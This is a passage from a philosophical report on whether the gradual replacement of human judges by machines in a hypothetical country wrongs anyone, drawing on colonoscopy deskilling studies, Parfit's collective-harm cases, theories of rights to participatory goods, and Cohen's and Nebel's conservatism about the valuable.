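Whether people lose skills is a separate question, and the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without the software.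 The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The software may have caused only part of that drop, or none of it. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the medical literature, mentions seasonal variation as another possible explanation. It found no other study with direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skills this way.

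A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. They measured the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before and 27.2% after. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after, which was not a statistically significant change from the original 31.9%.

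The trials may not conflict, because the Polish doctors were still using the software with other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. In Scientific American, Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, says he wants more research to confirm the effect.

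Neither the Claude research nor the colonoscopy trials can show what would happen to a whole society. The Claude researchers looked at individual conversations and did not follow people over time or test what they could do unaided. They also don't count every lost skill as disempowering, citing people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The colonoscopy trials involved doctors who had already learned the procedure, and spotting a polyp is quite different from deciding whether a frail patient should have surgery. Ruth's country loses its judgment mainly because young people never learn to judge, which could happen even if no experienced judge got worse.

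### Could they have refused?

The test case rules out coercion, but in a real country the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe might make it expensive to refuse to use machines. *Who's in Charge?* adds that people working alone would probably first lose out to people working with machines. A solicitor who insists on weighing every case herself may then have to charge twice as much as a firm that uses them, and end up with no clients.

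Her choice is still free in one important sense, because nobody has threatened her and her clients are entitled to go elsewhere, as the old baker's customers were. If consent were worthless whenever refusing would leave someone much worse off, hardly anyone could validly accept a job. But she would have an ordinary complaint against anyone who wrongfully took away her alternatives, such as a large firm that bribed the regulator to make unaided practice illegal.

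When people compete, they can consent to each step without consenting to the eventual result. Imagine ten hospitals that each spend £1 million a year on training doctors to make hard decisions. A hospital that stops training saves the money and can hire doctors whom the others have trained. Suppose that each hospital would lose £3 million a year if training disappeared everywhere, but almost nothing if only one hospital stopped. Each hospital does better by stopping, whatever the others do. But if they all freely choose to stop, each ends up £2 million a year worse off, which none of them wanted.

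A hospital that kept training doctors while its rivals poached them would have a grievance in Feinberg's sense, because the rivals would be freeloading. But that grievance is about the unfair sharing of training costs. It would disappear if all ten hospitals had openly agreed to stop training at the same time, even though judgment would still die out.

### When each step is too small to matter

Each hospital in that example might also say that its own withdrawal made no difference. Derek Parfit tests this kind of excuse in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with an invented case. A thousand torturers each have one victim. Every day each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and each turn increases his victim's pain by too little for the victim to notice. By the end, the victim is in agony. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once for every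 victim. Every victim still receives a thousand turns and suffers just as much, but no torturer has made any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers, and he thinks it obvious that they act wrongly.

Suppose that 1,000 courts, clinics, schools and councils in the test case each train ten people a year, and that fifty of them close their courses each year between year 0 and year 20. Each closure removes ten of the original 10,000 training places, and at first a young person who wants to learn can easily find a place elsewhere. After twenty years no places are left, though each institution can say, with some justice, that its own closure hardly mattered.

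Parfit replies that we should look at what people do together. Someone can act wrongly by joining in when he knows that enough others are doing the same, and that together they will cause great suffering. By this reasoning, an institution has a better excuse if it didn't know what others would do than if its own contribution was merely small. The first council to close its course may not have known that others would follow. By year 10 half the courses have gone, so a council that closes the 501st knows it is adding to a much larger loss.

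Another approach, from Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000), ties responsibility for what a group does to intentionally taking part in it. This explains the torturers' guilt very well, because they share a project. It is harder to treat the councils and clinics as partners, since they are just saving money for similar reasons at around the same time.

Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), denies that every step could be harmless. If a thousand turns take a victim from mild discomfort to agony, he argues, at least one turn must make a difference that the victim could report, and each torturer risks being the one who makes it. Suppose that judgment survives in the test case as long as 100 institutions teach it. The 901st closure, which leaves 99, is then decisive. An institution that doesn't know its place in the sequence has a one in 1,000 chance of making that closure. In a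 country of 50 million people, that risk is as bad in expectation as certainly causing 50,000 people to lose their judgment.

Julia Nefsky, in a reply to Kagan published the same year, objects that there may be no such decisive step, just as there is no single grain whose removal stops a heap of sand from being a heap. A separate practical difficulty is that, if the closures are public, the 30th institution to close knows it isn't the 901st, though it also knows that it has brought the 901st closure one step nearer.

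Each turn of the switch adds about the same small amount of pain, but each closure removes a larger share of the remaining courses, from one in 1,000 at the start to the only one left at the end. The council that shuts the last course in year 20 therefore cannot say that its decision was too small to matter. It could say that ten trainees a year were never going to preserve judgment across a whole country. That may be true, but then those who closed their courses earlier bear more of the responsibility.

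All these replies depend on the victims having a right not to be tortured. They show how a thousand people can violate that right when none of them does noticeable harm alone, but they cannot show that anyone had a right to the training courses. If a thousand customers each buy one loaf fewer from the old baker, they may ruin him together, but they haven't wronged him, because none of them owed him their business. Ruth gave up whatever claim she had, but a colleague who wanted to go on judging and protested as the courses closed gave up nothing. If he had a claim to begin with, the fact that each closure contributed little does not defeat it.

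## Can one person have a right that a shared practice of judging survives?

Ruth's colleague Martin hears family cases in the same building, and he writes to the ministry every time a training course closes. The last course closes in year 20, and by year 25 he has no cases left because every couple in his district prefers the machine. Nobody has sacked him or forbidden him to judge. If anyone has wronged him, it is presumably because he had a right that other people keep the practice going, and they let it end.

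### Why Martin can't judge alone

Martin cannot judge alone, whereas a pianist can play without an audience. He could take old files home and write rulings on them, but he would settle no dispute and answer to nobody. He needs parents with a real dispute, lawyers who argue each side, a higher court that may overturn him, and colleagues who will tell him he was too hard on the father. Older judges taught him the work, and it will end with his generation unless he has someone to teach.

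Judges may have a further tie to the people they judge, because they could one day trade places. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that in a democracy the people who make decisions should themselves be subject to such decisions. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a motorist of dangerous driving may one day stand trial herself, and someone like that motorist may sit on the jury. She therefore judges him as somebody who could have been in his place, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this makes the verdict a form of self-rule. They intend this defence of human judgment to hold even when machines make fewer mistakes than people. A machine can't go to prison, so they suggest that courts will be ready for robot judges once they have robot defendants. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*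 (2023), they add that role reversal makes room for mercy, which they think nobody could automate even in principle.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal is valuable because it serves other ends, and that a country with machine judges might achieve those ends in another way. This is plausible for some ends. If we want jurors to imagine themselves on trial so that they won't be cruel to people unlike themselves, a machine with no social class to favour may not need that restraint. The reply is less plausible for self-rule, which seems to require that the decision come from people who will live under it.

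The idea also fits juries better than it fits Martin. He could divorce and end up in family court himself, but the parents who appear before him would need years of training to take his place. Their children could still get that training. By year 100 of the test case, the machine and the citizens it judges can't change places, because the machine has no child to lose and no citizen could decide the case.

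If Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are right, judging is something citizens do for one another, and much of its value depends on how many of them might take a turn judging. But that is an ideal for a whole legal system, and it doesn't follow that Martin has a right to it.

### Street lights and parties

Some goods benefit many people at once, and each person can enjoy them alone. A street light helps a man walking home at night just as much when no one else is on the street. Marmor (2001), in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, calls a good public when one person's enjoyment of it takes little or nothing away from anyone else's. Clean air and national security are also public in this sense.

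A lively party is different, because nobody can enjoy it alone. Marmor calls goods of this kind common goods, and he includes democracy, solidarity and a national culture. Writers use these terms differently. Raz, in *Rights and Politics*, uses "common good" for anything that serves the same interest of everybody in a society without competition, such as clean air, and he calls a party a "shared good". This report follows Marmor's usage.

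Participatory goods are a narrower class of common goods. In *Rights and Participatory Goods*, Morauta (2005) defines a participatory good as one that consists in an activity requiring more than one person. When two friends spend an afternoon together, the afternoon is part of their friendship, not just a way of producing it. A national literature, by contrast, is a common good for which some people can write the books and others can read them.

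Judging provides all of these. Safer streets and more reliable contracts are public goods that well-run courts provide, and the machines in the test case provide them at least as well. Pride in living in a country that settles its own disputes is a common good, which people may share even if they never set foot in a court. The good Martin has lost is the participatory one, which lawyers, judges and teachers have only while they argue over hard cases, correct one another and pass on what they have learned.

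The comparison with a party is imperfect, because few parents enjoy a custody hearing and many want only a decent result and to go home. The people who get most out of the practice of judging may be those who do it for a living, and they need the other participants more than those participants need them.

### Raz on rights and collective goods

Raz (1988), in *The Nature of Rights*, gives the version of the interest theory that most of this debate relies on. Applied to Martin, his argument about collective goods runs as follows:

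1. Martin has a right that judging survive only if his interest in it is a sufficient reason to put other people under a duty to keep it going.
2. That duty would burden a great many people, who would have to pay for the practice, learn it or submit to it.
3. One person's interest in living in a certain kind of society is hardly ever enough to justify so large a burden.
4. So Martin almost certainly has no such right.

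The argument depends mostly on its third step. *Responsibilities that Do Not Derive from Rights* (2008) quotes Raz's defence of that step, which appeals to what he calls the common view that his interest in a prosperous, cultured and tolerant society doesn't oblige anyone to make his society so. This appeal doesn't prove the step, and Morauta points out that Raz concludes only that individual rights to such goods are unlikely.

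Some invented figures show what Martin's interest would have to justify. Suppose again that judgment survives as long as 100 institutions each train ten people a year, and that each trainee costs £50,000. The training would cost £50 million a year, or £1 for each of the country's 50 million people. That seems modest, but the trainees in the family courts also need real cases. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 couples who go to court each year must therefore appear before a human judge, and that human judges get five more cases in every hundred wrong than the machine does. Then 100 families a year will suffer a bad decision that the machine would have avoided.

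Martin's interest is serious, since he has lost the work he trained for and was good at. But it would be very hard to justify making those 100 families accept a worse decision so that he can keep his vocation. If 2,000 couples a year were happy to volunteer, the remaining cost would be £1 a head, and his claim would look much stronger. Raz's conclusion therefore depends on how heavy the burdens are, and they are heavy in the test case because the couples all prefer the machine.

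Martin might object that these figures leave out everybody else who would benefit. Morauta thinks other people's interests can help to justify a right. In his example, a mother who cares for a severely disabled child has a right to money from the government. Her interest alone may not justify the payments, but her interest and the child's together may. Raz makes a similar point about his right to vote, which rests partly on everyone's interest in living in a democracy, including that of children who can't vote. Martin could likewise appeal to the interests of Daniel, who wanted a human being to decide his case, and of anyone else who would rather live in a country that can still make its own decisions.

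This helps him less than one might hope, because the mother and her child both gain from the same payment, whereas the litigants in the test case disagree, and Martin would serve most of them worse. Raz also holds that the rights of judges and other officials rest on the interests of their office and ultimately on those of the community. If Martin's right to hear cases is of this kind, he loses it when the community no longer benefits from his exercising it.

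The community may still benefit in ways the country doesn't measure. Raz calls a good a "framing good" if it makes many other goods possible, as general respect for property makes trade and home ownership possible. Human judgment may be a framing good too, since without it there would be no juries or barristers, and perhaps not much informed argument about whether a ruling was fair. Raz thinks people's interest in their own society's framing goods is more fundamental than most of their other interests. But he also thinks a society could have different framing goods and still give its members good lives. He thinks this is true even of private property, and the people in the test case could say the same about judging.

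Even if Martin has no right that judgment survive, the country may have had a duty to preserve it. In *Right‐Based Moralities* (1986), Raz argues that people need acceptable options to lead autonomous lives, that collective goods supply many of these options, and that some fundamental duties therefore don't derive from anyone's rights. On this view, the country might have breached an undirected duty by letting judgment die out, without wronging Martin.

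### Could anyone owe him a practice?

Jeremy Waldron objects to such rights because of the kind of good involved, so his objection would apply even if the burdens were light. His *Can Communal Goods be Human Rights?* (1987) responded to people who had begun to describe peace, economic development and a healthy environment as human rights. As Marmor reports the argument, a right must rest on the importance of one person's interest considered on its own. But a communal good, such as the conviviality of a party, is valuable to the members of a group considered together, so no individual can have a right to it.

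Marmor replies that Waldron has confused the thing that has the property with the people who benefit from it. Conviviality is a property of the party, but the guests enjoy it. *Revisionist Theories of Rights* (Harel 1998) adds that one person's interest might be the whole justification for a duty even if we can't describe that person's benefit without mentioning someone else's. These replies are convincing. Martin couldn't have had his career without other people, but its end is still a loss in *his* life.

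The legal philosopher Denise Réaume reaches a conclusion like Waldron's from the nature of participation. With a participatory good, taking part *is* the good, so an individual right to it would oblige others to take part. Réaume thinks this obligation would be too demanding. She also doubts that it makes sense to oblige anybody to take a genuine interest in something, since nobody can compel that. She concludes that only groups can have rights to participatory goods.

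Marmor doesn't think such duties are impossible, since parents may have a duty to love their children even though no one can force them to. He objects to them on moral grounds. A common good generally exists only where enough people value it, so giving Martin a right to one would put his neighbours under a duty to value what he values. Marmor thinks this would seriously attack their autonomy, because people's choice of values is a large part of what makes them who they are. A government may require them to do things that promote culture, but shouldn't require them to care about it.

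Morauta tests Réaume's view with a jazz trio. Stephen, the trumpeter, is exhausted and would much rather stay home than play that evening's session. He plays only because he has obligations to the other musicians and their record label, yet the three improvise as inventively as always. So people can produce a participatory good even when one of them takes part only out of duty, and another member of the trio could have a right that Stephen play. Morauta calls this an actualization right, meaning a right that the activity take place. He accepts that nobody could have such a right to friendship if friends must spend time together willingly.

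Judging seems closer to jazz than to friendship. Many countries oblige their citizens to serve on juries, and a juror who would rather be at work, or who doesn't think juries are a good idea, can still listen to the evidence, argue with the others and change her mind. So neither Réaume's point about willing participation nor Marmor's about imposing values rules out a right to a practice of judging.

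But Stephen agreed to play with these particular people, and he owes them an evening. Martin needs thousands of litigants, students and lawyers for decades, and none of them agreed to anything. Ruth may owe Martin something like what Stephen owes the trio. If they are halfway through hearing a case together, she should finish it before leaving for her new job, but she doesn't owe him the rest of her career.

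The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* draws on the work of Peter Jones to raise a further difficulty. Suppose only one member of a nation had a right that the nation govern itself. His compatriots would then govern themselves because he was entitled to it, and he would have a say over their lives that they lacked. The same would be true of Martin if he alone had a right that the country go on judging. Giving every citizen this right would make them equal, but then one citizen who wanted the practice to continue could oblige the other 49,999,999 to keep it up after they had all stopped wanting it.

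### What Martin could claim instead

People often have a weaker right, which Morauta calls conditional, to take part in something if enough other people choose to do it. A man's right to marry is like this. Nobody has a duty to marry him, but others mustn't stop him if he finds someone willing. Marmor similarly holds that once a common good exists, people may have a right not to be shut out of it, and in some cases a right to a fair share. He doesn't think anyone has a right to political power as such, but he understands the right to democracy as each citizen's claim to an equal share of the political power that exists.

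In year 10 of the test case, rights like these would protect Martin. Half the training courses are still running, and some couples might still want a human judge. If the ministry forbade him to hear them, or a course turned away applicants because of their religion, somebody would have a complaint. In year 30 he has the same right, but it is of no use to him because no one comes to his court.

By year 100 there is no shared practice of judging left. Marmor made a similar point about Yiddish culture in 2001. He thought nobody had a right to it because no distinct minority in any liberal country still practised it, as opposed to just speaking the language. Some Hasidic Jews would probably dispute that description of Yiddish culture, but it fits human judgment in year 100 well.

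A conditional right also does less for judges than for people who speak a minority language. Two Welsh speakers can talk without anyone's help, but a custody ruling has to bind a parent who hates it, so the state must usually be willing to enforce it. In year 60 the last people to train as judges are 65, and Daniel might well find one who would hear his case, but his former wife and the state would both have to agree. Parents who can agree on who should decide are probably not the ones who most need a judge.

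Martin would have a stronger complaint if somebody had deliberately destroyed the practice. Réaume thinks the rights that protect participatory goods are mostly rights against outsiders, who must not interfere and may sometimes have to help. A company that sold custody machines would interfere if it bought the last training courses to close them, and a government would interfere if it made teaching the subject a crime. Réaume assigns these rights to groups, but an individual could surely have some of them, since the company and the government would also stop Martin from doing something he was free to do.

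Nobody does anything like that in the test case. Couples go elsewhere, and young people train for other work. If the only other speaker of Martin's language gave it up and spoke English for the rest of her life, he would lose something precious, but he could hardly accuse her of violating his rights. It is harder to say that a council violates no one's rights when it closes a course that still has two applicants. The council has ended something the applicants wanted to join, but it has wronged them only if it owed them its support.

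Perhaps it did owe them support. Preda, in *Group rights and shared interests*, argues that a linguistic minority asking the state for schools is claiming a share of resources, not a participatory good, and that each member can have a separate right to such a share. Children may have their own claims to an education, but Leila is already 20 when the last course closes. She wants to learn how to decide hard cases, and Martin is still there to teach her. She needs a room, some old files and part of his salary, and no family has to accept a worse decision for her sake. Her interest alone could well justify a burden of that size.

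Leila has another argument if, as Raz holds, an old right can create new duties when circumstances change. People have long had a right to take part in politics, but Raz thinks that in a modern state with an enormous bureaucracy, this right also obliges the government to publish its plans before adopting them and its reasons afterwards. In the test case, citizens' votes on the machines' aims are worth little if nobody can tell whether a ruling serves those aims, and learning to decide such cases themselves might be the only way to tell. The right to take part in politics could then oblige the state to teach Leila and anyone else who wanted to learn.

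This is the most promising of the claims, because it could prevent part of the loss. If several thousand people a year learned in this way, the country would still have citizens who might be able to take its decisions back. They would be inexperienced, though, if like Leila they had only worked on cases that someone else had already settled and had never had to face a parent and answer for the result. The claim is also weaker if few people make it. Preda suggests that each person may have a right to some resources for a healthy life, but that a city needn't set up a public bicycle scheme unless it would meet enough other people's claims too. Similarly, if Leila is the only applicant, the state may owe her weekly tutoring but not a law school.

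### If a group holds the right

Some of these difficulties shrink if the right belongs to a group. On Raz's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a group has a collective right when its members' interests in a public good together justify a duty that no single member's interest could. One pedestrian can't oblige a city to build a network of safe walkways, but all its pedestrians together perhaps can. Two million citizens who wanted human judges might likewise outweigh the 100 families, even though Martin alone could not. If the members hold the right jointly, they have a complaint together that none of them has separately. If the right belongs to the judiciary or the nation as a body distinct from its members, that body could have a complaint even if no living member minded. Preda thinks that shared interests can't produce a jointly held right at all, and that we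 must choose between separate rights for individuals and a right of the group as a distinct body. The nation's case is especially difficult because its own citizens let judgment die out, and people can't hold a right jointly against themselves. A thief who robs a bank wrongs the bank without necessarily wronging each of its clerks. Similarly, even if the judiciary did have a right that the country violated, we would still have to ask whether anyone had wronged Martin.

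## If no one is wronged, what makes the loss bad?

Suppose nobody in the test case has a valid complaint. Daniel had no right to a human judge, Ruth gave up whatever claims she had, and nobody owed Martin the survival of his profession. Many of us would still feel that something bad had happened by year 100. We might be responding to an impersonal bad, which makes the world worse without being worse for anyone. We might instead be thinking of people who lost something but have no complaint, like the old baker, or we might be mistaken.

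### Mill's automatons

Mill considers a similar case in the third chapter of *On Liberty*, where machines in human form could build houses, grow corn, fight battles, try lawsuits, and even put up churches and say prayers. He thinks it would be "a considerable loss" to replace even the people of his own day with such machines, though he regarded those people as starved specimens of what human beings could become.

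In Mill's example, though, the automatons replace the people themselves, which anyone might regret, whatever they thought about judging. In the test case the people remain, and only their judging has gone. Mill's remark just before the example is closer to the test case. He grants that a man who lets others choose his plan of life might be guided along a good path and kept out of harm's way, but asks what his "comparative worth as a human being" will be. Since the man comes to no harm, Mill can't be worried about bad results.

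It is harder to tell whether Mill means a loss to the man or to the world. He says that our mental powers, like our muscles, improve only with use, and that developing them makes each person "more valuable to himself". This suggests that an undeveloped man has a worse life, even if he is content with it. But Mill also says that people who develop their individuality become "a noble and beautiful object of contemplation". That could equally describe a cathedral, which doesn't benefit from being beautiful. His official theory favours the first reading, because he rests the book on people's interests. He may well have meant both, and his example gave him no reason to separate them, because in it the people and their excellence disappear together.

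Mill was also writing mainly about people who let others run their lives. Ruth and her grandchildren still run their own. If their judgment weakens, they mostly become worse at deciding other people's cases.

### What the statistics miss

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) gives a more exact account of what is lost. It defines a practice as a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. People who try to meet those standards achieve goods internal to the activity, and over time they extend human abilities and ideas of what is worth achieving. The University of Edinburgh's *Missing the point?* (2026) gives chess as an example. The game's internal goods include a certain tactical awareness and strategic imagination, which people can gain only by playing properly. Money and status are external goods because people can get them in other ways, so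 someone who cheats may win the prize without becoming a better player.

Judging seems to fit the definition. Its external goods include settled disputes, safer streets and Ruth's salary. Its internal goods might include the ability to see what matters in a messy family history, or to tell when a sound general principle should give way. MacIntyre also counts the good of a certain kind of life, such as a painter's, as an internal good, and a judge's life could have this good too.

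The machine supplies most of the external goods, and supplies them better. These goods matter, and For Work / Against Work's *On MacIntyre* quotes Keith Breen's reminder that MacIntyre thinks they "genuinely are goods". But nobody becomes more discerning when a machine produces a ruling, even if the ruling is excellent in the way a painter's portrait can be.

MacIntyre also distinguishes practices, such as medicine, from the institutions that house them, such as hospitals. In the test case the courts and hospitals survive, and the country's statistics measure how well these institutions work. So every figure could improve while the practice died out.

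MacIntyre's idea of internal goods explains what the country could have lost without noticing. It doesn't yet show that the loss is impersonal, because he treats these goods as good for the people who take part in a practice and for their community. It also doesn't show that this practice should have continued. Copying manuscripts by hand had internal goods too, and few people think we should have refused the printing press.

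### Keeping what we have

The philosopher G. A. Cohen's *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something of greater value could replace them. We can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us, and Cohen thinks that neither is the same as valuing the amount of value it contains. He adds that we should accept some things as given and not reshape everything to suit our aims.

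In one of his examples, someone happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one, treating the statue as a mere container for beauty. Likewise, a country that drops human judging as soon as machines do slightly better treats judging as a mere container for correct rulings.

Cohen did not think this bias should always take priority. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes a draft in which Cohen declines to say how far we should honour it when it conflicts with other truths. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (2013), a paper on whether his view rules out improving human beings, reports that Cohen thought justice always outweighs it. In the earlier example, 100 families a year would suffer a bad decision if enough couples had to appear before human judges. If justice entitles those families to the better decision, Cohen would have to let the machines decide,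 though he would still want the country to regret what it had given up. His view therefore allows that a loss can be bad even though the people who brought it about did nothing wrong.

Samuel Scheffler starts from what it is to value something. Matthes (2013), in *Engaging with the Past*, quotes him asking what it would mean to value things but "to see no reason of any kind to sustain them". If Martin said he valued judging but didn't care whether it survived the year, we would doubt him. Scheffler also compares tradition to personal routine, because both can help people feel at home in time. A judge who learned from older judges and teaches younger ones may see herself as looking after something that began before her and should outlast her. This explains Martin's letters to the ministry well, but not why somebody who never cared about judging should regret its end.

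A consequentialist, who judges actions by the value of their results, might say that none of this calls for a special bias. Sass points out in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* that an old thing may be more valuable than its replacement once we count its history. Human judging could likewise have been more valuable than machine judging all along, in ways the country didn't measure, in which case replacing it was a loss by ordinary consequentialist standards.

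Sass thinks this reply deals with many of Cohen's examples, but perhaps not all. Even if a historic building and the more convenient office block that could replace it were equally valuable overall, many people would see a stronger reason to keep the old building. Sass suggests that we may owe respect to a cultural heritage, or that a good person would cultivate a connection with it. If so, a country that casually discarded judging might have acted wrongly as well as suffered a loss, though it would have wronged nobody.

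### Three kinds of conservatism

Even if Cohen is right about statues, we need to know why something's mere existence should count in its favour. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three answers, which lead to different conclusions about the test case.

Nebel calls Cohen's answer *existential* conservatism, the view that we have reason to preserve any existing thing that is valuable apart from its usefulness. In year 10 the country therefore has a reason to keep human judging. By year 100 there is no human judging to preserve, and if the machine courts have acquired some value of their own, the country has a reason to protect them from anyone who wants to bring back human judges. Nebel finds this kind of result odd, because conservatives usually want to restore what they have lost. If All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college, had turned itself into a Christian rock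 label and could reverse the change, Cohen would surely have wanted it to. The view also seems to protect too much, since nobody has to preserve a sandcastle for ever.

According to *attitudinal* conservatism, which Nebel attributes to Scheffler, we have reason to preserve valuable things that we ourselves value. Valuing something involves attachment, and Scheffler thinks we can't be attached to something that doesn't exist yet. This explains why Martin needn't feel the same loyalty to a future machine as to his own profession. But only Martin and others who share his attachment have this reason to preserve the profession. Once the last of them dies, nobody has that reason, so a country could remove its grounds for regret by ceasing to care. Nebel objects that we would have reason to save a great work of art or an ecosystem even if nobody appreciated it.

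Nebel prefers *object-affecting* conservatism, the view that we have reason to preserve things worth caring about for their own sakes when survival is good *for them*. People are the obvious example, but Nebel is inclined to include artworks and relationships. If two friends fall out permanently, that seems bad for the friendship as well as for the friends. The end of judging might likewise be bad for the practice itself, even if nobody minded. Machine courts wouldn't make up for this, just as the birth of a baby doesn't make up for somebody else's death.

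Nebel rejects the idea that value is an impersonal quantity, like mass, that any container might hold. But a loss that is bad for a practice and for no person is still an impersonal bad as this report uses the term, because a practice isn't someone who can complain or receive an apology.

It is much less certain that judging is worth caring about for its own sake. Nebel thinks pleasure isn't, because we want it for the sake of whoever feels it. Perhaps we likewise want good judging only for the sake of litigants and judges. He also says that a conversation can reach its proper end, after which prolonging it does the conversation no good. A critic would seem too quick to say that judging reached its proper end when machines learned to do it, because disputes still arise in the test case and someone or something has to settle them.

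Nebel has another example that fits the test case better. Suppose people lost the capacity for sexual pleasure but gained a greater capacity for intellectual pleasure, and felt better overall. He thinks the loss would still be regrettable, because it is reasonable to hope that people will go on feeling good in the particular ways they now can. The country in the test case also loses a human capacity and does better overall, at least by its own measures, though it gains a machine rather than another human capacity.

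### Improving people and replacing them

If we have reason to keep human capacities as they are, we may also have reason not to improve them. Cohen imagined a man who replaces his defective flesh, piece by piece, with perfect artificial parts, and called the scene "ghastly". He also didn't want to remove all our bad traits, because he thought faults such as envy help make human beings the particular creatures we cherish.

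*Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* concludes that Cohen's view gives us some reason for regret but no general objection to enhancement. Some enhancements conserve valuable things. A man whose envy is destroying his marriage might take a drug to reduce the envy and so save the marriage, which matters far more to him. Other changes improve a thing without destroying what it is. All Souls College has installed plumbing and electricity over the centuries and is still All Souls, though a glass tower in the middle of its main quad would not preserve its character.

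Software that finds old rulings for Ruth is like the plumbing, because it saves her time and leaves the decision to her. A machine that invents practice cases for trainees might even help conserve judging. The machine that decides custody cases neither leaves the decision to a judge nor helps conserve judging, even if the courts keep their robes and Latin mottoes. The slow pace of change doesn't help, because the practice still died out.

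The paper raises another difficulty for Cohen. The human beings who exist now are particular people, and it is unclear how a bias towards existing things could cover people who don't exist yet. A girl born in year 0 never had the skill of judging, so nobody destroyed hers. A conservative can reply that the thing worth conserving is the practice of judging, which outlives the people who take part in it, as a college outlives its fellows.

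A valuable thing's age seems to matter, as well as its existence. The paper imagines Michelangelo destroying his *David* to make an even better statue of Eve, which seems terrible. Destroying the *Eve* as soon as he finished it, to make something better still, seems much easier to accept. This is because the *David* has a long history with us that the new *Eve* lacks. Human judging also has a very long history, which gives it more protection than a recently invented method of ranking job applicants.

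### Does anyone need to take part?

Matthes thinks all these writers put too much weight on preservation. In his view, we have reason to preserve a valuable thing only if, and because, somebody can engage with it in the right way. We engage with a painting by looking at it and with a meal by eating it. If a museum locked the *Mona Lisa* in a dark vault where nobody would ever see it again, the painting would still be valuable, but we would have no reason to preserve it.

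Cohen disagreed. He thought people in a world where everyone was blind could still be glad that it contained beautiful paintings. The people of year 100 might similarly be glad that human beings once judged. But a practice, unlike a painting, exists only while people engage in it. Matthes gives the example of the tango, which can't be kept in storage. The country could keep every ruling Martin ever wrote and still have no human judging.

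On Matthes's view, the country has a reason to keep judging alive in year 10, because plenty of people can still do it and others could learn. He requires only that people be *able* to engage, so their lack of interest doesn't cancel the reason. He also thinks there is little point in preserving a dance in secret for a select few, so keeping human judging alive only in a single closed academy would defeat much of the purpose of preserving it. By year 100 it is hard to say whether any reason remains, because that depends on whether people could teach themselves to judge again.

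Matthes's view makes the loss less impersonal. He thinks a thing's value matters in practice only if it can be value for someone or something. He would find little to regret in losing a practice that nobody could ever have taken up, though he doesn't claim that every valuable thing must increase somebody's well-being.

### A language and a way of life

Real losses may be a better guide than statues. In *Another View of Endangered Languages* (1992), the phonetician Peter Ladefoged describes a man in Kenya who spoke Dahalo, a dying language. When Ladefoged asked whether his teenage sons spoke it too, the man said they could understand it but spoke only Swahili. He was smiling, and seemed proud that his sons had been to school and knew things he did not. Ladefoged asks himself who he is to say the man was wrong.

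Suppose the man was right, and every other Dahalo family has equally good reasons for speaking Swahili. Then nobody wrongs anyone, but when the last speaker dies, the world loses sounds, jokes and distinctions that no other language quite reproduces. Many people think this loss is bad, even if the gains outweighed it. If schools and employers demanded Swahili, the choice may never have been really free, and the families may have a complaint about how the country treated Dahalo. But that doesn't explain why we would regret the end of the language even if they had no such complaint.

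Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) describes a loss that did involve serious wrongs. The Crow, a people of the northern Plains, hunted buffalo and fought their neighbours. The United States took most of their land, confined them to a reservation and ended their wars with other tribes, although it had not defeated them in war and some Crow scouts had fought on its side. Their chief Plenty Coups later said of the years after the buffalo went away, "After this nothing happened."

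Lear takes this remark seriously. A Crow warrior could plant his coup-stick in the ground in battle to mark a place from which he would not retreat. On the reservation, a man could still push a stick into the earth, but nothing he did would count as planting a coup-stick, because the way of life that gave the act its meaning had ended. In year 100 of the test case, someone could put on Martin's robe and read out an opinion about a child, but that wouldn't count as deciding a case.

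The wrong done to the Crow is separate from this loss. If the United States had returned all the land in 1930 and paid generous damages, it would have repaired part of the wrong without bringing back the old life. If the Crow had instead given up that life freely, the government would not have wronged them, but the same acts would still have lost their meaning.

The comparison is limited because the Crow lived through their loss and suffered terribly, so it was plainly bad *for them*, whereas nobody in year 100 remembers judging. The Dahalo case is closer in that respect, but the man's sons had another human language to speak, while the people in the test case have no other kind of human judging. Lear also describes Plenty Coups hoping that his people would find a good way to live that he could not yet imagine, which shows that a person can mourn a way of life without believing that nothing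 good will follow it.

### Is it bad only for people?

A defender of the person-affecting view can treat these examples like the fallen yew, by pointing to people who lose something. The end of Dahalo is bad for old people who have nobody to talk to, for linguists, and for grandchildren who might have enjoyed the songs. The end of judging is bad for Martin and for Daniel. Once we have counted these losses, perhaps nothing is left to regret.

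We can test this by removing the people who lose from the test case. Suppose that everyone who wants human judges happily moves to a country that still has them, and that nobody who stays behind ever misses judging. If the loss still seems bad, Martin's disappointment can't be the reason. But our reaction is weak evidence, because we live in societies where people still judge and, like Martin, we may be attached to the practice.

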